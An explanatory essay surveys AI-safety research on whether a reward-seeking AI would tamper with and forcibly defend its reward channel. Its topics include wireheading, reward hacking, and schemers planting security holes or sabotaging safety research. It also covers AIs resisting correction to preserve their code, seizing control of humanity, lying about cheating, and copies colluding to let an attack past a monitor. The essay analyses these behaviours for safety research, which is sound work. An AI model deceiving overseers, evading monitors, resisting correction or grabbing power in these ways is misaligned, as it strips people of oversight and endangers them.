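# Whether a reward-seeking AI would seize control of its reward channel or be cheaply satisfied

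## What it means for an AI to seek reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a grader scores the result, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is called the reward. Developers choose rewards that they hope will track what they want, such as working code or helpful answers. An old worry in AI safety is that a system trained this way might come to want the reward itself instead. Researchers disagree about how dangerous such an AI would be, partly because people use "reward" loosely, sometimes for the score, sometimes for the task and sometimes for whatever the AI is after.

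### One coding task

Companies first train a language model to predict text in a very large body of writing, then apply reinforcement learning. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a simplified coding agent. Its reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that rates the answer.

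Say the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates, and there are ten tests. The model makes two attempts. One copes with a single date format, passes six tests and gets 2 points from the reward model, for a reward of 8. The other copes with every format, passes all ten and gets 3 points, for a reward of 13. The training program then changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes. A common textbook version of the change looks like this:

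change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt | task)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the attempt, ∇ gives the direction to move the weights that raises that probability fastest, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward over the attempts. The average is 10.5, so the better attempt gets a factor of +2.5 and the worse one −2.5. On similar tasks, the model will now be slightly more likely to handle every format, and whatever computation inside the model led it to do so will have more influence.

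The reward is an input to the training program. Nothing in the formula gives it to the model, which may never see it. The tests, the reward model, the code that runs them, the hardware and the people in charge all come between the model's output and the recorded number, and together they make up the reward channel. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward, and in this case it is a single attempt.

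### Being shaped by reward, hacking it and wanting it

A model trained with reward on thousands of coding tasks learns to write tidy functions that work. Reward shapes every system trained this way, so its influence alone doesn't show what the model represents or aims at. The model may have learned excellent coding habits without having any concept of a grader.

If the ten tests use the same ten lists of dates every time, a function that recognises those lists and returns stored answers will pass all ten without sorting anything. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces the idea with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his daughter to gold. The fault is in the specification, and an agent can exploit it without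 knowing that it is cheating. For example, a well-known game-playing agent learned to drive its boat in circles, crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race, and there is no reason to think it had a concept of being scored.

A reward seeker does have one. It represents the reward process and chooses its actions for the reward it expects from them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, treat this as a matter of degree: how far a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. They also treat it as a matter of context, since a model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in ordinary chat. (Their usage is wider than most, and takes in approval from evaluators and monitors outside training.)

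A reward seeker and a model with a rote habit of hardcoding answers will behave differently when their beliefs about what earns reward change. If both become convinced that the tests no longer count and that only the reward model's opinion of the code's readability does, the reward seeker will ignore the tests and polish its comments, while the other model will keep hardcoding answers. A reward seeker may also write honest code as long as honest code scores best, so an absence of hacking is weak evidence that a model does not want reward. Hacking does not show that a model wants reward, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, classes a fixed tendency to hardcode answers as reward hacking rather than reward seeking. Mallen suspects that such tendencies are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and may break down outside familiar settings.

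"Wanting" is shorthand here. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean only a description of behaviour that helps predict an AI's choices. They don't claim that some part of the network has the form of a desire, and wanting in this sense does not require the AI to feel pleasure.

Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking and means altering the reward channel itself. Replacing the test script with one that always reports ten passes is tampering, and so is overwriting the 13 with a million. Storing the answers to the date tests is not, because it exploits a weakness in the task and leaves the channel unchanged. The older term "wireheading", which recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, describes an agent securing its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. It can matter which number the agent changes.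 Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an AI that edits the reward in a log file has done nothing to strengthen the behaviour if the training program still uses the original. A reward seeker in the strict sense would care about the number that enters the update.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that a system trained on reward won't necessarily seek reward, however clever it becomes. Turner was arguing against a demanding form of reward seeking, in which an agent reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

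Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot works, it runs computations like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it", and the update after each button press strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner describes this as reward chiseling patterns of thought into the network. If the robot later learns that the button exists and what it does, it has no evident motive to seize it, because training has never strengthened a thought of the form "do this to get the button pressed". A robot that cares about clearing rubbish and understands its own training also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about button presses and leave the rubbish where it is. Turner thinks this is roughly why most people do not wirehead. Given the values they already have, they don't want to become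 the person it would make them.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that selecting for something does not generally produce an agent that wants it. Evolution, for example, selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours wanting red objects as strongly as wanting reward.

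Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the reward-maximizing policy. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world, because they require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so there would soon die.

He qualified this claim in ways that later proved important. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the formula above. He acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, while each task-specific habit is strengthened only by its own task. He expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary value. He had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

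### Why training might produce a reward seeker anyway

That last gap is large. The robot ignores the button because thoughts about the button come only after its other values have formed. Before its first graded attempt, a language model has already been trained on reinforcement learning textbooks and many arguments about reward-seeking AI. Its reasoning can include "the grader probably checks edge cases" from the start, and if that thought leads to a better score, the update will strengthen it along with everything else that helped. Turner himself describes this path. In his example, someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes slightly more inclined to act for reward.

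The red-object argument has a weakness too. It needs reward and the intended goal to coincide, and graders make mistakes. Suppose one of the ten date tests is wrong and insists that 31 June is a valid date. A model that wants correct code passes nine tests and scores 12. A model that wants reward works out what the faulty test expects and scores 13. The gap is small, but over many tasks the updates keep pushing the same way. (They push towards a habit of satisfying faulty tests as well, so this alone does not single out the reward seeker.)

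Mallen and Shlegeris put these considerations into one framework, the behavioural selection model. In this model, a pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For the coding agent, the causal chain runs from actions to tests passed and reward-model score, then to reward, and then to influence over how the AI behaves once it is in use. We can judge how well a motive would fare by placing it on this chain and asking whether pursuing it competently would increase that influence.

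Several very different motives do equally well on that test. An AI could want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected by training, such as being deployed. Mallen calls AIs with any of these motives fitness seekers. An AI could instead be a schemer, which wants some distant result, such as a world run to its liking, and behaves well in training to keep its influence until it can act. Or it could have a mix of narrow motives, such as passing tests in some situations and sounding well informed in others, that together earn as much reward as a fitness seeker or a schemer would.

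Training on new kinds of task favours a single general goal over the patchwork, which has no piece that fits them. "Find out what scores well and do that" works immediately, provided the model can tell what scores well, and each new task strengthens it again. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn general patterns of text rather than memorising passages, because every passage updates the general pattern. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post built around a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, even reasoning about reward that starts out very rare can dominate by the end if the tasks are diverse enough. The diversity required plots against the starting probability as nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in that probability multiplies the required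 diversity by roughly the same factor. The model is too simple to give thresholds for real training, but it does show that the verbal argument is coherent.

The framework leaves plenty of room for other outcomes. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. Training stops well short of the best possible score, and many current models probably finish it without trying certain hacks that would have raised their score, so the habits they bring from pretraining still matter a lot. Developers also test models before release, and may reject or retrain one that visibly pursues a high score. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat success in training as strong evidence about an AI's motives that still has to be weighed against a prior, much as in Bayesian inference.

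Turner's central point, that reward does not become an AI's aim simply because training uses it, still holds. But his reasons for thinking that an AI is unlikely to seek reward apply much better to a robot that learns from scratch than to a language model that already knows what a grader is and trains on many kinds of task with imperfect scoring. Such a model could plausibly come to seek reward, and experiments by Højmark and colleagues on training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 suggest that this has already happened to some extent.

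### Reward as an end and reward as a means

An AI can pursue reward for its own sake, or because reward protects something else it cares about. A schemer wants high scores in training because low scores would lead to an update that changes its goals, and it will stop wanting them once they are no longer useful. An influence seeker is a fitness seeker that wants its own patterns of thought to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, and it too will give up reward now if that helps it to last. An AI might even seize the reward channel without wanting reward. Quintin Pope, in a remark that Turner quotes, observes that an AI might want control of the reward button just to keep anyone from changing its values.

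All of these look alike while people are watching and scoring. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test" to tell them apart, in which developers truthfully offer high reward for revealing misaligned behaviour in a contained setting. An AI that wants reward for its own sake should accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer or an influence seeker should decline and keep its motives hidden. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any question about reward with long speculation about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, until its reasoning supported almost any interpretation.

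The dispute about takeover concerns an AI that wants reward for its own sake. One view is that such an AI, if capable enough, would seize its reward channel and defend it against people, because they could otherwise lower its reward or switch it off. The other is that it would care only about its score on the current task, which people could easily supply, so it would be far less dangerous than a schemer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) leans towards the second view. It calls fitness seekers "notably safer" in many ways than classic schemers, but still treats them as a serious route to human disempowerment. Which view fits a given AI depends on how far ahead it cares about reward, how much more reward it could get by force than by doing as people ask, and how likely force is to succeed.

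## The argument that a reward maximizer would take over its reward channel

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) modeled an advanced AI as an idealized agent that learns from experience how its actions affect its reward, plans far ahead, and picks the plan it expects to bring the most total reward. They argued that such an agent would take control of its reward signal and then use every resource it could get to keep that control. These two claims rest on different assumptions, so it is possible to accept the claim about control and reject the claim about resources.

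### The box and the camera

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter introduce the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. They stipulate that the number is always right, which sets aside the usual complaint that the designers measured the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete program of the real world, so it has to learn what its reward depends on.

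Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number that the camera sees. The two have always matched, so past data cannot separate them. An experiment can. The agent could slip a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the box shows 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it:

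| Situation | Reward predicted if the box sets it | Reward predicted if the camera sets it | Reward that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper covers the box | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The agent gets a 1, which falsifies the hypothesis its designers hoped for. No experiment could have had the opposite result, because every number reaches the agent through the camera. Nothing it observes can therefore be evidence against the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that learns about its goal from observations can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

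A rational agent will run the experiment if the reward it expects to gain from what it might learn exceeds the reward it gives up by testing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agent has a million steps ahead of it and gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance. If that hypothesis is right, covering the box earns an extra 0.4 per step, or 400,000 in all, so the expected gain from testing is about 4,000. A test that takes one step loses at most 1. But an agent that cares about only its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other should not run the test.

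Once the test has ruled out the box, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the same strategy in an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, and so glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. This report calls such behavior reward tampering, and it does not depend on a flaw in the specification. Cohen therefore dislikes the phrase "specification gaming", because it suggests that a more thoughtful designer could have avoided the problem, when even a perfect measure of the world's goodness has to reach the agent through something physical.

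### The assumptions behind the tampering

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions one at a time. Four of them get the agent as far as tampering:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands that information can be worth paying for.
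3. It does not start out overwhelmingly convinced of the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.

Two more get it from tampering to takeover:

5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents, such as people, if winning is possible at all.

When asked which assumptions mattered most to the argument, Cohen named the agent's openness to the camera hypothesis and the existence of some route to power. A long time horizon matters just as much, although it isn't listed separately, because it means the agent gives up little by experimenting compared with what it could gain.

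Turner's objection that training on reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward challenges the assumption about hypotheses. One of the podcast's hosts gave the example of a breeder who breeds from the best performer in each litter of dogs. The descendants will get very good at the task, and none of them need ever learn that anyone was selecting. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what counts as success, and it can only do so from something it observes, such as the score. Cohen argued that the agent has a reason to interfere with whatever it treats as evidence about its goal, and he doesn't mind whether people call that reward. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

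This reply works well for an agent that gets feedback as it works. It is weaker for a system that learns during training and is then used without receiving any reward, because such a system might do well with fixed habits or a fixed idea of its goal. Researchers have trained game-playing agents in levels where the prize is always on the right, and the agents then run to the right even when the prize has moved. Cohen thinks this failure to test alternatives limits how capable an agent can become, since a better one would try both directions and see which gave reward. But he grants that some of these agents no longer receive reward when the prize moves, so they have no way to find out. He concludes that agents without feedback during use will be less useful for some jobs, but this doesn't show that they will seek reward.

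The hosts also raised evolution, an example that Turner uses too. Cohen answered that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer. It can act only on lives actually lived, and sperm banks have not existed for long enough to have much effect. A training program with a model of the world can generate situations in which an old habit no longer brings reward, and train the agent on those. That would help remove habits that merely correlate with reward. It is unclear how much of this developers actually do.

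Cohen himself designed the strongest counterexample to the assumption of rational planning. His agent considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. For a drastic new plan, some model will always predict disaster. When every option looks bad, the agent defers to a human mentor, and over time it learns that the mentor's actions are safe. Dangerous rational planning is therefore not inevitable, but Cohen still treats it as the default because avoiding it took deliberate design, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that value information in the usual way.

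The argument depends largely on whether the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously. A chess program might not. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while the alternative involves a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and some way of getting that computer to record a win that never happened. A rational agent that only sees a chessboard would never devote a move to the alternative. Cohen accepts this, and that his argument doesn't apply to such systems. He thinks it does apply to an agent whose work requires it to understand computers, cameras and people. Such an agent already has a detailed model of the machinery, so adding "and my reward comes from this part of it" makes the model only slightly more complex. A language model that has read about graders is much closer to this agent than to the chess program.

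One of the hosts suggested that designers could train the conviction in by putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen objected that if the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original and just as dangerous. He did not rule out that enough such additions would eventually make it too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to try it. This leaves a gap in the argument, because nobody has shown how strong a bias designers would need or how hard it would be to produce.

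The assumption that an agent can find tests that require little sacrifice also fails in chess, where an agent with about twenty legal moves has no obvious way to experiment on its own reward. Cohen replies that an agent with many more options, and the intelligence to use them, can usually find such a test. He concedes that the assumption fails for myopic agents, which care only about the near future, because an experiment uses up a large share of the time they care about.

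### Why full reward is not enough

An agent with a photograph of a 1 taped over its camera already gets the maximum reward at every step, but it still has a reason to act. According to the University of Oxford account, unlike a drug, the photograph doesn't impair the agent's ability to think. The agent can still foresee that someone might remove the photograph, and it chooses its actions to maximize all future reward, of which today's is a very small part.

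When a host of Hear This Idea suggested that the agent could seal itself in and keep people out, Cohen asked, "But what if a comet comes?" If more effort would cut the chance of missing out on a million years of full reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent will make the effort. Nothing in its aim penalizes spending energy, which people tend to feel is bad in itself. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that people would be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

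An illustration gives a sense of how much defence is worth. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step while it holds the channel. At the start of each step there is a probability p that it loses the channel for good. The chance that it still holds the channel at step k is (1 − p)ᵏ, so its expected total reward is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p

With a 1% risk per step, the total is 99. If the agent cuts the risk to 0.1%, the total rises to 999, and at 0.01% it rises to 9,999. The agent gains by having more steps, while the reward per step never exceeds 1, so capping the reward per step does not remove the motive to defend the channel.

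The sum depends heavily on how far ahead the agent cares. If it cares only about the next five steps, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the total from about 4.85 to about 4.99, which would justify very little effort to protect the reward channel.

The illustration also assumes that the agent already controls the channel, but an agent that doesn't would first have to take it over. Suppose people are supplying full reward, with a 1% risk at each step that they stop for good, which makes the arrangement worth 99. A takeover attempt might lead to the safer position worth 999 or fail and leave the agent with nothing, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 99/999, or about 10%. If people were more reliable and the risk was 0.2%, their offer would be worth 499, and the agent would need a chance of about 50%. (Improving people's offer in this way is part of the idea behind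 Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*.) So an agent can have a permanent motive to secure its reward and still have good reason to behave.

Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents that are only somewhat advanced, because anything short of a full takeover would alarm people, who would turn the agent off and so reduce its long-term reward. This makes the argument harder to test by experiment, since a long-term planner that couldn't yet take over completely would look much like an agent with no interest in its reward channel.

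One of the hosts thought that a clever agent would take the easier route of editing its own code to keep the reward in memory at its maximum. Cohen agreed that this could be part of the best plan, but not all of it. An agent that did nothing else would expect someone to notice and shut it down the next day, so it would still need to stop people from interfering.

The other host wondered whether fear of interference alone would lead even an agent with the right goal to take over, to protect that goal. Cohen allowed that an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might seek power to make sure things went well. But it would be maximizing how good the world really is, so by stipulation the result would be good. And if reward came from a person's actual satisfaction, the agent would have to consider that the person might not be satisfied with a takeover. On his account, the tampering matters because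 it turns the agent's aim into something it can pursue without people.

### Whether the agent could win

The argument assumes that some route to power exists. One practical objection is that taking over the world is very hard, and large groups of determined people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and claims only that an agent with enough different actions available probably has some way to do it, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. He thinks it plausible, though not likely, that AI this advanced is another 80 years away. The argument gives no threshold, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular system is past it. Designers can try to make the assumption false, for example by physically isolating the agent.

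The best objection to the assumption that the agent would beat people is that they could use other advanced AIs to watch it. Cohen replies that if those AIs are also reward maximizers of the kind he describes, they would tamper with their own reward given the chance, and the most capable agent could offer them that chance by promising to secure every agent's reward forever if they kept quiet. Two equally capable agents would have similar reasons to cooperate, since neither would gain much from a fight and both would benefit from, for example, a system for deflecting comets that protects both of their cameras.

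Cohen compares rewarding one agent for thwarting the other to having two people shoot basketballs from opposite sides of the court in the hope that the balls collide above the hoop every time. Eventually one of them will make a mistake, and the balls won't collide.

These replies work if the overseers share the flaw, but they don't address overseers that care about something else, care only about the next hour, or have no reason to believe the promise. The bargain Cohen describes also requires a good deal of trust between agents that would each deceive people for reward.

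### Agents that can alter their own inputs

Ring and Orseau had reached a similar result with a shorter argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They started from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. They gave this agent a "delusion box", which is any device that lets it rewrite its inputs before receiving them.

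An agent that maximizes reward will use the device to set its reward to 1 once it is confident enough that it has one. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a device, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if it leaves the device alone. Using the device is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), where the last term counts full reward whenever there is no device. The agent will therefore use the device by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71% if r̄ is 0.6.

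Ring and Orseau compared three other agents. One seeks a goal that it recognizes through its observations, and another tries to predict its observations correctly. Both also use the device, but they have to replace their observations with false ones, so they can no longer see the world. The reward maximizer only has to alter one number and can keep observing the world. The third agent seeks knowledge and leaves the device alone because it would learn nothing from made-up inputs.

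Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent can either stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that always gives itself a reward of 0. As long as its code is intact, it sets its reward to 1. It therefore gets full reward only while its code survives, so the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. This supports the claim about defence without relying on the example of boxes and cameras. The proof covers an agent that already knows how its world works, though Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave the same way.

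A reward maximizer could survive without taking over, however. Ring and Orseau mention that their goal-seeking agent might reach a safe state by hiding or negotiating, as well as by eliminating threats, and a reward maximizer would have the same choices. Their result accounts for the motive to survive, but concluding that the agent would use force requires something like Cohen's assumptions about power.

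In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked which kinds of agent have a reason to tamper. They drew diagrams with an arrow wherever one thing can influence another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to what it is maximizing. Because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible, the method can prove that a motive is absent but not that one is present.

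Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds. The reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

and a and b are settings that the agent can flip between −1 and +1 by standing on certain squares. At the start the settings are wrong and favour rocks. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects them. Everitt and colleagues describe how three agents would act:

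- A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it will go on to receive. It sets both a and b to +1 and collects everything.
- Another agent judges future states by the reward function it has now, and foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour. It leaves the settings alone and also keeps away from the user, so it goes on collecting rocks.
- A third agent also judges by its current function, but plans as if it would keep following that function whatever happened. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the settings, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

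The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time, so it gains by changing the function. The other two agents score every future state with today's function. Rewriting the function to give higher rewards would not raise those scores, so they have no incentive to do it. This result requires that the reward function not affect the world directly, for instance through other people reading it and reacting, and that it score states of the world rather than its own settings. For the agent that foresees its own later behaviour, the function must also carry no useful information about how the world works.

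Everitt and colleagues' analysis counts against the view that every capable learner must seize its reward channel. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* similarly recommends agents that value states of the world as their own model represents them. But an agent that does not want to rewrite its reward function may still resist correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. Their safer agents are also not reward seekers in the sense used here, since they care about what the function measures and not about the recorded number. Cohen could accept this analysis and still ask how designers would get such an agent if it has to learn what to value from signals it can interfere with.

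### An AI that wants a button pressed

Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) describes how someone might create the dangerous kind of agent on purpose. Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does, with a model of the world and a learned sense of which plans are good. Its developers wire its reward to a button on a wall. Once the AI understands the world fairly well, they show it a video feed of the button and press the button a few times. Byrnes compares this to getting someone hooked on a drug. The AI should then want more presses and be able to make skilful long-term plans to get them, much as a person needs only one good meal at a restaurant to start planning a return.

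Strictly speaking, this AI wants the button pressed, not reward itself. Byrnes compares this to wanting to eat when hungry, rather than wanting whatever eating does in the brain. The danger is nearly the same either way, because the button is part of the reward channel and people control it, so an AI that wants it pressed has a reason to take it from them.

Until the AI can seize its reward button or manipulate people into pressing it, it may be extremely useful. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He would wait a year before pressing, so that lawyers and accountants could look for anything illegal. The AI would want to pass the inspection even though it doesn't care about his welfare. It would cooperate only as long as earning the press was easier than forcing it. Once the AI can manipulate people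 or seize the button, Byrnes expects it to do so, and probably to want to wipe out most or all of humanity so that nobody can interfere. He is much less sure about the details. It might force people to press the button, drug them into wanting to, or build a robot to press it, and he says that nobody can easily predict how its learned preferences would extend to situations so unlike its training.

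He calls the scheme "a terrible plan" and is not reassured by the fixes he considers. Two copies of the AI could criticize each other's work, but both would want control of the buttons, so they would share an interest in defeating the arrangement. Hiding the button would keep the AI from fixating on it, but he expects that the AI would then value *seeming* to do the task and would try to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where it could gather power.

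Byrnes also discusses a more elaborate scheme from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI values secret number sequences, or tokens, which its operators hand out one by one and can quickly destroy. The first is worth 99% of all possible value to the AI, the next is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating less than 1%. If losing that token means losing the rest, rebellion is worth at most 0.98 of the remaining value, while cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone. Limiting the total value and delivering most of it early leaves the AI too little to gain from the distant future to justify rebelling, which a limit per step does not achieve. Bostrom worried that the AI might not trust its operators to hand over the tokens. Byrnes adds that nobody currently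 knows how to give an AI a chosen final goal, and he thinks that the tokens, adapted to his kind of AI, would be only marginally better than a button on a wall.

He does not think his argument conflicts with Turner's, since he claims only that developers could make an AI that wants the button. Some might have good reason to try. One commenter on the post suggested that deliberately training AIs to seek reward could help for a while, because it might make them less likely to scheme for long-term goals. The commenter wanted these AIs to care only about reward within the current episode, which could reduce the risk that they seize the reward process.

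## Why caring only about the current episode limits the danger

An agent that has taped a 1 over its camera goes on to fight people off only because it cares about a very long future. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", an AI that values reward for its own sake and understands its own training, but doesn't care about reward beyond the current episode. He thought it would plausibly seize control of the reward process if that brought it more reward before the episode ended. He still found it much less frightening than a schemer, because it has little use for slow plans and will show its bad behaviour to anyone who rewards it for that. He also thought people moved too quickly from believing that a model wants the kind of reward training pushed it towards to believing that it wants to maximize reward over all time. His argument is less reassuring if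 episodes are long, and it can be hard to tell how long an episode is.

### What counts as an episode

Developers usually call some natural-looking unit an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and give a reward at the end of it. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. What matters for an AI's incentives is the "incentivized episode", which is the stretch of time over which training actually penalizes the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on what happens in August, so training cannot have punished the model for ignoring August. The incentivized episode is then six months at most, and it may be far shorter. (A model could still come to care about August for other reasons, much as evolution produced some people who care about the next trillion years.)

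A simple game can test whether training rewards an agent for looking beyond what its developers call an episode. Each day, the agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If the agent learns to take the point, the developers are right about the episode's length, but if it learns to give, training is rewarding it for looking past the day. Krueger and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with simple agents, and Carlsmith reports that basic policy-gradient training learned to take the point. Another method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings. It sometimes ended up giving nearly 90% of the time, even though its designers had set it to ignore reward from later days. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent that usually gives has also usually received points from the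 day before, so its average reward for giving looks high.

Selection outside the main training loop can have a similar effect. Suppose developers train a thousand agents on a hundred games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. Carlsmith thinks this pressure may be much weaker than the pressure from direct updates, but he recommends checking the details of a training process before trusting the label "episode".

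In the Redwood Research essay on fitness seekers, Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share one reward, so a single transcript can contain two episodes. Suppose a model hardcodes the answers to ten coding tests and gets a reward of 13. In the same transcript, the developers then ask whether it cheated, and they score its answer separately for honesty. An on-episode reward seeker answering that question cares only about the reward for its answer, not the 13, so it should confess. If one reward covered both the code and the answer, and fell when the developers discovered cheating, the AI would have a reason to lie. An episode can also span many transcripts, for instance when ten copies of a model build a program together and receive one reward for the result.

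Mallen's definition is easier to apply than Carlsmith's, and the two should give the same result in ordinary cases. They give different results for the Q-learning agents, whose training favoured giving even though each day was rewarded separately.

### Too little time to take over

Suppose that no AI could take over, or seize its reward process, for at least six months. Carlsmith points out that an on-episode reward seeker with shorter episodes than that would have no reason to start or support an attempt. If it found out that other AIs were planning one, it would hand over the evidence if people would reward it for doing so. A schemer, by contrast, might start preparing immediately, which Carlsmith calls "early undermining". It could plant security holes in a company's code, or produce safety research designed to fail in a way that helps the schemer.

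The arithmetic of defending a reward channel changes too. If the agent in the earlier illustration cares about only 50 steps, and p is again its risk per step of losing the channel, its expected total is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰] / p

Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the expected total reward for the episode from about 39 to about 49, and even perfect security would raise it only to 50. With no time limit, the same cut raised the total from 99 to 999.

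With the time limit, the takeover attempt needs about an 80% chance of success, compared with about 10% without one, even if it happens immediately. A real takeover would also take time. Suppose the agent keeps receiving reward from people while it prepares, and wins the safer position only after step 40. Even if success were certain, its expected total reward would rise only from 39.1 to 39.4.

This calculation assumes that people are giving full reward. An agent that gets only 0.2 per step for honest work expects a total of about 8, but it could expect about 39 at the same risk by altering its score to read 1. A short horizon therefore weakens the motive to *defend* the channel much more than the motive to tamper with it. An AI stuck on an impossible task might overwrite its score with a minute left in the episode. Mallen thinks such an AI might not care much about getting caught, because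 the consequences come after its reward and the current episode is its only chance. Its attempts to grab reward could be frequent and crude, which would make them easier to notice than a schemer's.

Carlsmith also argues, more loosely, that an AI with modest goals has less use for power. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of space and time can always use more power, while one that wants between three and five paperclips by 5 pm today can get over 99% of what it values without doing anything destructive. He doesn't think this comparison is reliable for arbitrarily capable AIs, since even a modest goal, such as solving one maths problem correctly, could lead an AI to take over computers to keep checking its answer.

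### Copies that do not share a goal

Companies run many copies of the same model at once and may use one copy to monitor another. If the model is a schemer, the copies may both want the same distant outcome, which gives the monitor a reason to let an attack through. Two on-episode reward seekers have no such shared aim, since each wants reward on its own episode. Mallen expects a reward-seeking monitor to report the other copy, because it gains nothing if the attack succeeds and, by staying silent, risks a low score if developers use the case for training.

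Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will score this case. Covering up the attack costs it 0.05 in expected reward and brings in nothing, so it reports. But 0.05 is very little, and even a weak promise of future reward from the attacker could outweigh it. Mallen suggests that developers could delete the records of monitoring runs, so that an AI that took over could not go back and reward that particular run. He isn't sure how much this would help. (Whether selfish copies can strike and keep such bargains is a further question.)

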